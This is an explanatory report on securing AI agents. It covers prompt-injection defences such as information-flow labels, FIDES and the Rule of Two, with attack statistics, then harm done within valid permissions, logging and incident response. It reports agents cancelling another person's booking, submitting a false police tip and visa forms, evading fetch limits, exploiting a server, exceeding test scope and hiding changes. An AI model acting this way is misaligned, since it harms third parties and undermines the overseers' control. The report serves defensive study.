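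The policy can treat the parts of a call differently. For example, to send Dana a summary of an email, the model must choose the recipient in a trusted context, but the summary can come from untrusted text.

FIDES can also limit the isolated model to a fixed list of answers, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether an email contains an invoice. One word from that list can't carry a hidden instruction, so the company can let the planning model see the answer and act on it.

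Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one of the benchmark's strongest standard attacks. They counted successful attacks and, separately, the share of tasks each design completed when there was no attack:

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
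| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Agent that can pass variables but not open them | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Like CaMeL, the third design keeps all untrusted data away from the planner, but it has no quarantined model to read that data. The design stopped every attack even without policy checks, because the planner never received an injected instruction.

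FIDES with policy checks also stopped every attack and, except on travel tasks, completed more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. On travel tasks, the policy allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little. GPT-4o also sometimes misused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

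These zeros are more reassuring than a low rate from a trained model, because the policy check depends on labels and not on the attacker's wording. Repeatedly rewriting the email would not help. But the protection depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, whereas a company doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. It might, for instance, trust its own order database and overlook a comment field where a clerk has pasted text from a supplier's email.

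The researchers also corrected AgentDojo's automatic scores by hand. The benchmark had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, all in Slack. The researchers excluded some kinds of result, including attacks that only changed the text of a message without affecting the agent's plan or revealing confidential data. A company might still care about these if, for example, a false summary persuaded a clerk to approve a payment.

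### Fewer requests for approval

Earlier tests found that agents built on secure designs such as CaMeL and FIDES completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected agents. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because an unprotected agent would, in practice, need a person to approve its consequential actions. They therefore measured how many tasks each agent could finish without approval. The unprotected agent had to ask before every consequential action, while the secure agents asked only when an action failed a policy check.

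With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Prudentia, the researchers' new version of FIDES, reached 59.1%. It shows the model which labels and rules apply, so the model can avoid opening a variable when doing so would block a later step.

They also tested Prudentia on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where the agent had to post a comment or upvote a post. Planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. The test is close to an ideal case for the design, because the agent can upvote a post without reading it.

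When an agent has to read untrusted text, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the harness then treats everything in the email as trusted, including any instructions hidden from the user in white text.

Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people will stop harmful actions when asked to approve them, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code did not. Labels reduce the number of requests people judge, which should help, but they don't ensure that people judge the remaining ones well.

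### Meta's Rule of Two

Labelling every field is a lot of work, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler version. Without human approval or another reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

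The rule applies the idea behind information-flow control to a whole session instead of to each piece of data. It is close to the session limit Parkinson and colleagues proposed, and both build on Willison's "lethal trifecta".

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could tell it to forward private messages to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties:

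| Property removed | Change to the assistant |
|---|---|
| A | It reads only emails from trusted senders |
| B | It has no access to real private data, for example because it runs in a test environment |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

The invoice agent broke Parkinson and colleagues' limit, and it also breaks this rule unless a person or another reliable check approves its payments. The company could also let the agent pay only into known suppliers' existing accounts. That would stop it from paying a stranger, but a dishonest supplier could still use a planted instruction to get paid twice.

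Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the web pages, and any instructions planted in them, stay in the agent's context.

The rule's simplicity has drawbacks. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw) objected that a combination of A and C can still do harm, although Meta's diagram marked it as safe. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can edit the company's website could publish an attacker's message without access to private data. The rule may also block harmless work because it doesn't consider whether the untrusted text influenced an action. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a user may approve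 a request without reading it.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the agent has to read untrusted text to know what to do next. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If FIDES opens the file, its policy requires it to block the payment specified there, which leaves the user's bill unpaid.

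The company can make such tasks safer by limiting the agent to a short list of choices. After reading a supplier's email, the isolated model might have to choose between "pay", "dispute" and "send to a clerk". An attacker could then influence the choice but not add a new action. This is a large improvement over giving the agent access to every tool, but it helps much less when one of the choices is what the attacker wants. If the isolated model relies on the supplier's email to answer "Has the supplier delivered the goods?", a single false "yes" is enough for the attacker to get paid.

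Labels can also miss information that an agent reveals through its behaviour. Suppose the invoice agent may not disclose the company's budget but writes to a supplier only when there is money left for another order. The supplier learns something about the budget by receiving an email. FIDES stops the agent from copying the budget figure into the message but doesn't stop this indirect leak. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking all such leaks would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then use almost no tools whose effects an outsider might observe.

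CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia rely on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. An attacker who alters a tool's description can put an instruction into the planning model's context, where no label marks it as untrusted. The designs also don't check whether the planning model understood the request. If Dana asks the agent to pay $6,200 and the model requests $62,000, all the data may be labeled trusted even though the amount is wrong.

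## Harm done with valid permissions

Harm within permission is harm that an uncompromised agent does through actions its permissions allow. It can happen without anyone attacking the agent, stealing its credentials or lying to it, as when an invoice agent pays a genuine supplier twice.

In its March 2026 comments to NIST, Anthropic argues that existing security frameworks have no category for harm an agent does with valid permissions. NIST's documents assume that harm comes from either an outside attacker or a person who deliberately misuses the system. Anthropic says this is because conventional software doesn't pursue objectives, so there was little need for a third category before agents.

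Anthropic points to three documents besides those on attacks and secure development. A footnote in NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, AI 800-1, excludes accidental harms to public safety. NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, listed misaligned or badly specified goals as a risk in its first draft, but not in the final version of July 2024. NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, gives seven examples of incidents, all of which begin with "an attacker". Its advice on detection focuses on signs such as stolen credentials and unusual network traffic, which an agent doing its normal work with its own credentials may not produce.

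The gap has narrowed since then. NIST had already asked about uncompromised models in its request for comments, and NIST, NSA and CISA now have a category for agents that break their operator's limits without being told to. But that category may not cover an agent that misreads a vague request, because the agent may not break any limit.

### Anthropic's three examples

Anthropic describes three agents that stay within their permissions and pursue the user's stated goal:

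- **Deleted emails:** A user asks an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.
- **Calendar message:** An agent without access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a one-to-one calendar invitation.
- **Inferred salaries:** An agent with no access to the HR system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

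Some of the classical controls could have stopped these agents, but only in particular forms:

| Control | Deleted emails | Calendar message | Inferred salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only with a cap on deletions | Yes, if the agent can't edit descriptions | Partly, by removing the offer letters |
| Zero trust | No | No | No |
| Segregation of duties | Yes, if a person sees how many emails will go | Yes, if a person approves each invitation | Only if a person checks the answer before anyone receives it |
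| Information-flow control | No | Only if the recipient may not read the data in the message | Only if someone labels the combined data as more sensitive |

Zero trust fails in all three cases because the agent is correctly identified and has the permission it uses, so repeating the check gives the same result.

Suppose the user in the first example received 1,200 emails last month and has 300 from the person in question, of which 40 are in both groups. The user wants to delete 40 emails. The agent deletes

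1,200 + 300 − 40 = 1,460

which is 1,420 too many. Setting permissions for this task wouldn't help if the software that sets them misreads the sentence in the same way. In fairness to the agent, its reading is the more literal one, and a new assistant might have done the same. A cap of 100 deletions per task would stop the agent, and a prompt reading "Delete 1,460 emails?" would probably make the user look again.

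Whoever set up the agent in the calendar example blocked a tool, but presumably wanted to stop the agent from messaging people. A narrower permission could let it change a meeting's time but not its text. The payment references that the invoice agent can fill in are a similar hidden channel, and most business software has several such channels.

The salary example is the hardest to prevent. Suppose a budget gives $520,000 for the salaries of a team of four, and three offer letters give salaries of $120,000, $125,000 and $135,000. The fourth person earns

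$520,000 − $380,000 = $140,000

although no document the agent read contains that figure. Under the usual labelling rule, anyone who may read all the sources may also read what software derives from them, so the labels allow this. Database researchers call this the inference problem, and they were working on it long before AI agents existed. The company could move the offer letters out of shared storage, which it should do anyway, but other documents might reveal the same salary.

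### The gym-booking incident

In August 2026, ABC News reported a case in Australia in which Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, had asked an agent to book him into popular gym classes. The agent was OpenClaw running Anthropic's Claude, according to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier had used this sort of story as a hypothetical in his talks.

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ABC's account of an agent that reported it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the spot of the person in first place, and Bird was now third.

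The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, responded the next day. ASD (2026) connects the case to specification gaming, which NIST's request for comments had also named as a risk. Bird wrote in a blog post quoted by OODA Loop, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." Bird had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

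The story depends heavily on Bird's own account. He works for an AI company, and one commenter on Schneier's blog distrusted the story because its source had a financial interest in AI.

If the account is accurate, the agent technically had permission, because the gym's system let it cancel other people's reservations. The gym obviously never intended this. An ordinary check that a reservation belongs to the customer cancelling it would have protected the person in first place. Bird could also have set up the harness to let the agent cancel only his own bookings.

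ASD repeats its earlier advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class already sounds like such a task, and Bird had no way of knowing about the flaw in the gym's software that made it risky. ASD's advice that a person review an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other users, fits this case better. Moving up a waiting list means passing someone else, so the agent should have told Bird that it couldn't do this fairly.

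### The false police tip and other unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
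- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Exploiting a flaw goes beyond valid permissions in any ordinary sense, since that is what an attacker does. Submitting a public form is at the other extreme, because anyone may do it.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

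The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the agent sent it. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, so the spam filter did more to protect the investigation than any control on the agent.

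Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic withheld details and the names of the organisations, partly at their request, but it notified each government agency involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

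A Korean summary on a software developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), points out that the cases described in detail arose in tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

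### Three causes

The cases have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

| Cause | What the agent does | Cases | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Acts on a reading the user didn't intend | Deleted emails, false police tip | Ask the user before acting |
| Shortcut to a goal | Achieves the goal by a means the user would reject | Cancelled gym reservation | Require approval for effects on other people |
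| Working around a restriction | Meets a limit and finds another route | Calendar message, inferred salaries, URL shorteners | Enforce the limit on the effect and not just on one tool |

Better wording helps most when a task is ambiguous. It helps less when an agent works around a restriction, since the agent may have understood the task. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence" and, as reported in Fortune, said it accounted for most of the cases.

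Some cases have more than one cause. Bird asked *whether* he could move up the list, and the agent treated the question as an instruction. It took a shortcut by cancelling a stranger's reservation, and it got around one of the gym's limits by booking classes too far ahead.

In all three categories, the agent is still trying to do what the user asked. Separate research covers agents that act on their own motives against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. In case studies published in 2026, Anthropic describes agents that altered records and hid a code change. Such an agent may also have valid permissions, but clearer instructions would not fix its behaviour.

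### Were the permissions just too coarse?

A security engineer could reply to Anthropic that these agents had too much access. The gym should have checked who owned each reservation, the calendar agent should not have been able to write free text to other people, and the page-fetching tool should have checked where a shortened URL led. On this view, "harm within permission" is a new name for badly written permissions, and the remedy is least privilege.

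The reply is right about many of the cases. Anthropic itself recommends narrower tools and notes that an agent that makes payments may not need to pay arbitrary recipients. But it adds that an agent for a single workflow can have tight permissions, while one that handles whatever its user asks needs broader ones.

OpenAI's example of the lapsing subscription shows how finer controls can work. The invoice agent's permissions may cover the payment, but its task does not include signing a new contract.

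OpenAI would add two controls. *Task-scoped authority* ties the agent's access to the job it has been given, and an *independent approval boundary* sends any new commitment to someone else. For the invoice agent, they could work like this:

1. The agent requests a $1,200 payment to the document-signing company.
2. The payment interface looks for an open purchase order and a delivery record, and finds neither.
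3. It refuses the payment and sends the request to a manager who may sign contracts.
4. The manager decides whether to renew. Meanwhile, the agent continues to pay routine invoices.

The interface stops the agent from making a new commitment because the commitment lacks the open order that every routine invoice has, so the agent doesn't have to understand contract law. This works only while the company's records are accurate. If someone set up a recurring order for the service last year and forgot to close it, the renewal will look like a routine payment.

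### How far rules can capture intentions

Whether a company can write its intentions as rules depends on the information available to the policy decision point. For each request, this includes the tool, the arguments and the relevant company records. A rule allows or refuses the request based only on this information. If it is identical for a request the user intended and one the user did not intend, the rule must allow both or refuse both.

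Suppose users make 1,000 requests a year that give the decision point identical information, and in ten of them the agent has misunderstood the user. A rule that allows these requests lets through ten mistakes, while a rule that refuses them blocks 990 legitimate tasks. No rule can separate the ten from the rest unless the decision point gets more information.

More company records would help in some cases, as the warehouse's delivery record does for invoices. The system could also ask the user. If each question takes a minute, 1,000 questions a year take about 17 hours, and the user has to read them carefully to catch the ten mistakes. The model is the remaining source of information, since it has the whole conversation in its context. It might infer that someone tidying a mailbox probably doesn't want to lose 1,460 emails.

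Limits on amounts, recipients and the number of actions are easy to write in advance. Rules about effects tend to last longer than rules about tools. For example, "No messages to anyone outside the team" covers email, calendar invitations and payment references, if someone has identified every tool that can send text.

The need for other rules is obvious only after an incident. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have thought of prohibiting an agent from using a murder inquiry for practice. A general ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip, but it would also have made the agent useless for anyone who wanted help with a form. Anthropic writes in its comments to NIST that whether a path is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see. The people who write the rules may not see that context either, because it doesn't exist until the task is under way.

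### Is this ordinary insider risk?

Companies have always employed people who do harm with access they legitimately hold, and the category Anthropic says is missing arguably already exists for them. NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 includes a control for insider threat programmes, PM-12, and its definition of an insider threat covers people who do harm unintentionally. It could include a clerk who deleted the wrong emails.

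Many of the controls companies use to manage insiders also work for agents, such as limiting what one account can do, requiring a second approval for large payments and looking for unusual activity.

The comparison is weaker on motive. Insider threat programmes often look for signs such as a grievance, debts or a plan to join a competitor, but the agents in Anthropic's three examples were trying to help. They are more like careless or inexperienced staff, whom companies mostly manage through training, supervision and reliance on their common sense. Few employees would need a rule against sending the police a made-up tip, and in OpenAI's example, an employee recognises that a renewal is a new commitment and asks someone.

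A clerk's misunderstanding of a policy usually affects only one office, but if a model tends to misread a certain kind of request, every agent built on it may make the same mistake, at thousands of companies at once. A manager who corrects a clerk can expect the lesson to last, while a company that rents its model can rewrite the agent's instructions but usually has to wait for the developer to change the underlying tendency. Anthropic said after the October cases that it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

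### Requirements on the model's behaviour

Even after a company has narrowed the permissions and added approvals, some decisions still depend on the model's judgement, although action-centric requirements were supposed to hold whatever the model decided. Anthropic's comments describe the execution environment as the layer that stops whatever got past the others, but the environment won't stop an action it permits.

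The requirements of 2023 to 2025 protected models against thieves, poisoned data and hostile inputs. Preventing harm done with valid permissions calls for a requirement on how an agent's model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft of such requirements for the company's own models. It runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

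Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft also ranks human control above finishing the task, and that Microsoft had not yet used it in training. So there is no evidence yet on how well Microsoft's models will follow it.

The rule addresses the third cause directly. It would require the calendar agent to report that it could not send a message, and it would forbid using URL shorteners to get around a fetch tool's limits. It helps less with ambiguous instructions, because an agent that has misread a request doesn't detect that it is breaking a rule.

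Even a compliant model can break a restriction it doesn't recognise. Suppose the invoice agent's search for a purchase order fails, and it finds a copy of the order in an old email. Using the copy shows initiative if the database was down, but it bypasses a restriction if the company had withdrawn the agent's access to that order. The harness can make the cause clearer by returning different messages for a technical fault and a deliberate refusal, and by naming the person to ask.

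Developers can also train models to ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude does so on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, over twice as often as in the simplest. This suggests that the model can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. Anthropic concedes that this doesn't show that the model asks at the right moments. A model that is confident in a misreading, as in the email example, would not ask.

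### How reliably models comply

To test whether a model will stop rather than break a rule, researchers can give it tasks it cannot finish within the rules and count how often it stops. They also need tasks it can finish within the rules, because a model that always gives up would get a perfect score on the first kind.

The most worrying result comes from a test with a different purpose, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

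The model may have believed that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In a September assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. However, the models in those incidents never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop the task.

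Anthropic concluded that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be true of the serious incidents, but the October report, a month later, described milder workarounds in everyday tasks.

Figures from routine monitoring are much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures include only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring found.

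The same summary reports a harder test in a coding environment, in which testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models are improving, but how often they comply depends heavily on the situation.

The unit of measurement matters too. An agent may generate hundreds of completions in one task. If it circumvents a restriction in 0.01% of them, independently each time, the chance that it does so at least once in a task of 500 completions is

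1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The invoice agent's tasks are shorter. If it handles 4,000 invoices a year with five completions each, the same rate implies two circumventions a year. Each might be harmless, such as opening a blocked web page, or it might involve splitting a payment in two to stay below the $10,000 limit.

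## Logs, incident response and undoing an agent's actions

If the invoice agent splits a payment in two to stay below its $10,000 limit, the payment interface allows both halves. Someone then needs the log to notice the two payments and work out what caused them. Getting the money back depends on how soon they read the log.

### What a conventional log proves

A conventional audit log might record the invoice agent's $6,200 payment in one line: "1 December 2026, 09:14:32, invoice agent, pay $6,200, supplier 118, allowed". The line shows that someone used the agent's credential to request this payment and that the payment interface allowed it under the agent's permissions. If the agent had used Dana's login, the line would show her name instead.

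Even this much holds only if nobody has altered the log. Agents should have no write access to it, but an administrator may. A common safeguard is to store a hash with each entry, which the software computes from the entry and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a system that the administrator can't change.

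The log line would be the same if a hidden instruction in the email had caused the agent to pay. With conventional software, an investigator could read the code to find the rule that led to the payment. An agent's reasons for a payment aren't in its code, so its log has to record more than a conventional program's would.

### A complete entry for one payment

OpenAI lists the minimum that a company should collect: who started the work, the agent, the task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the resulting effect. An entry for Dana's payment could look like this (all details invented):

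| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 48213; 1 December 2026, 09:14:32 |
| Initiating person | Dana, accounts clerk; signed in at 08:55 with password and security key |
| Agent | Invoice agent, certificate 7C19; model version 3.2; instructions version 14 |
| Task | T-3306, "Pay the invoices that arrived this morning" |
| Delegation | Dana to invoice agent; no sub-agents |
| Content in the context | Dana's request (trusted); email from supplier 118 at 08:41, hash e41b (untrusted); purchase order 5520 (trusted); no stored memory |
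| Requested action | Pay $6,200 to supplier 118, account ending 4471, for invoice 9027 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under payment rules version 31: Dana and the agent may both pay this supplier; order open; amount matches; delivery recorded on 27 November; payment token unused |
| Human approval | Not required: known supplier, unchanged account, delivery on record |
| Effect | Bank accepted payment, reference 88120; balance fell from $412,600 to $406,400 |
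| Reversal | Company can cancel until 17:00 today |
| Previous entry's hash | 9fd0 |

The policy decision includes the facts it was based on. If the goods never arrived, an investigator can see that the rule worked but the warehouse record was false.

The content field is the hardest to fill in because software can't identify exactly which text influenced the model. The entry therefore lists everything in the context, including memories from earlier tasks. Anthropic warns that an agent may store a false statement during routine work and act on it long after the source is gone, so each stored memory needs a record of when and where the agent got it.

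The log should take a payment's outcome from the bank, because an agent may report a failed payment as successful. Recording outcomes separately from requests also lets responders distinguish blocked attempts from completed payments.

No single component has all this information. According to OpenAI, an access gateway can show what an agent attempted and with what authority, the computer's own monitoring can show the state of the machine, and the harness can help explain the action's purpose. Anthropic calls the harness the natural place for logging because every action passes through it. But a thief using a copy of the agent's credential bypasses the harness, so a payment in the bank's records with no matching harness entry is a warning sign.

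The harness can also save the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is incomplete evidence of why the model acted.

### Why agents' logs are hard to use

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give a payment handled by several agents as an example of a case where an error is hard to trace. Agents may also start secondary tasks or create sub-agents that operators can't see.

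Suppose the company uses the separate reader, approver and payer agents, each with its own log. If they process 40 invoices in the same few minutes, an investigator may have to match entries by time and amount. The agencies recommend a unified log of everything that passes between agents and a record of who delegated authority to whom. In the entry above, the task number links the agents' logs, provided that every agent copies it into its own entries, and the delegation field records who delegated the authority.

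#### Actions that nobody can reproduce

Engineers usually investigate a software fault by rerunning the program with the same input. The agencies point out that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in context or changes in the agent's surroundings.

A clean rerun therefore proves little. If the agent misreads a particular invoice once in a thousand attempts, the chance that 100 reruns show no error is

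0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Reruns are still useful for estimating how often an error occurs, if the company has saved the exact context and can still use the same model version. But the log has to record what the agent did, because a rerun may not reproduce it.

#### Logs too large to read

A harness sends the model the whole context at every step, so a simple log stores the same text many times. Suppose a coding agent's context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each of 50 model calls. Saving the full context every time takes

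50 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 49) = 2.7 million tokens

or about two million words for one task. Saving the starting context and then only the additions takes 103,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. If the harness replaces old messages with a summary, the log also needs the summary, because that is what the model saw from then on.

Even if the log for each task is only as long as a novel, that is too much for a person to read. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logs, automated analysis combined with human review, and tool records that people can read. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions and to minimise private content. Keeping less content can make incidents harder to investigate. If the company keeps only the hash of a supplier's email and someone deletes the email, investigators can't tell from the hash whether the email contained a hidden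 instruction. The company should keep the original for at least as long as anyone can dispute the payment.

There is no settled standard for any of this. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several respondents to NIST's request for comments, including Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, called logging standards underdeveloped.

### When harm counts as an incident

A log entry may show that an agent did harm but not whether the harm counts as a security incident. That classification can determine who investigates and whom the organisation has to tell.

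US federal law defines an incident in section 3552(b)(2) of title 44 of the US Code, and NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61 Rev. 3, uses the same definition. NIST, NSA and CISA quote it in full. An event can qualify in either of two ways:

- It endangers data or a computer system "without lawful authority", or is about to, by threatening confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- It violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable-use policy.

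Anthropic argues that the first test does not fit an authorised agent, such as one using a calendar that the user gave it access to. It also says that harm often comes from what an agent does in the world, while confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the state of data.

Part of the difficulty is that "authority" in the definition could mean either permission or task authority. The agent that passed on a message through a calendar invitation had permission to do so, but it exceeded its task authority because nobody had asked it to send a message that way.

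The second test, which Anthropic's filing doesn't discuss, covers some of the same cases. A company could adopt a policy that agents may not use calendar invitations to send messages, and a breach of that policy would meet the test. But such policies cover only harm that the company thought to prohibit.

| Event | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's stolen credential to pay himself | Met | Met |
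| The agent pays a genuine supplier twice | Doubtful, since its permissions allowed both payments | Met if a security or acceptable-use policy forbids it |
| An agent infers salaries from documents it may read | Doubtful, since it had access to every document | Met if a policy forbids such inferences |

#### What the companies asked for and what has changed

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definition of an incident and SP 800-61 don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Anthropic asked NIST to develop shared terms and definitions precise enough to compare these failures across systems, but conceded that no definition can settle every case in advance. Microsoft took a similar position.

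NIST discussed new categories at its May workshop. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI, which keeps the words "without lawful authority", and another for harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI. The second category applies whether or not anyone acted without authority, and its examples include specification gaming. However, they suggested that NIST might limit it to harms such as those to national security and public safety, which would exclude a double payment.

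At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) noted in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the working definition for attacks covers cases in which an AI system is the victim or target.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition of a control incident that covers uninstructed breaches of "explicit or implicit" policies. Because it includes implicit policies, the definition could cover the calendar agent even if nobody had written a rule about invitations. The agencies also define a near-miss, so an organisation can count events that came close to being control incidents.

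*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that fits the new category much better than the old definition. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

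The October document is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The older definition remains in place. In November, NIST still listed an update to SP 800-61 as future work, and only Congress can change the statute.

AI developers are under growing pressure to report incidents. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told them to disclose incidents immediately. It also put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process. Developers will need to know which events count as incidents.

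A company can adopt its own broader definition. OpenAI counts any failure or misuse that has an "unauthorized effect" or plausibly could have one. This covers the double payment, because the company authorised the agent to pay suppliers but not to pay them twice.

### Stopping an agent

Suppose the invoice agent makes ten payments of $9,500 in five minutes one evening, and this sets off an alarm. A responder could proceed as follows:

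1. Stop the task, so that the harness makes no more tool calls, but keep the sandbox and the context as evidence.
2. Revoke the agent's certificate and task token, and block the token service from issuing new ones.
3. Search the log for every other credential that the task produced, including any that sub-agents or outside services hold, and cancel those that still work.
4. Cancel payments that are waiting to go out.
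5. Repair the effects, starting with those that will soon become impossible to reverse.

A responder needs to both stop an agent's task and revoke its tokens, which OpenAI calls "separate operations". Tokens can still work after the task is stopped, and revoking them doesn't stop a job already under way.

Step 3 is necessary because some services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the service that issued it, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires. A payment token that lasts two minutes will probably expire before anyone finds it, but one that lasts four months could cause a second incident long after the company thinks it has dealt with the first.

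Under strict least privilege, the harness deletes the sandbox when a task ends, which would destroy evidence during an incident. The harness therefore needs a separate emergency stop that saves everything first.

OpenAI recommends removing only the narrowest risky capability. For example, the responder might block payments but let the agent keep matching invoices to orders. That makes sense if the fault is clearly in the payments, but stopping the agent completely is safer if it may have followed a planted instruction.

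Some of the response has to be automatic. If the system pauses the agent after the tenth payment, the company has lost at most $95,000. If nothing happens until the clerk checks the account in the morning, the company could lose nearly all of the $600,000. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow actions that people have approved in advance, and leave ambiguous cases to human responders.

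In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated. For the invoice agent, the plan could be that clerks pay invoices by hand, which at 4,000 invoices a year is about 16 per working day.

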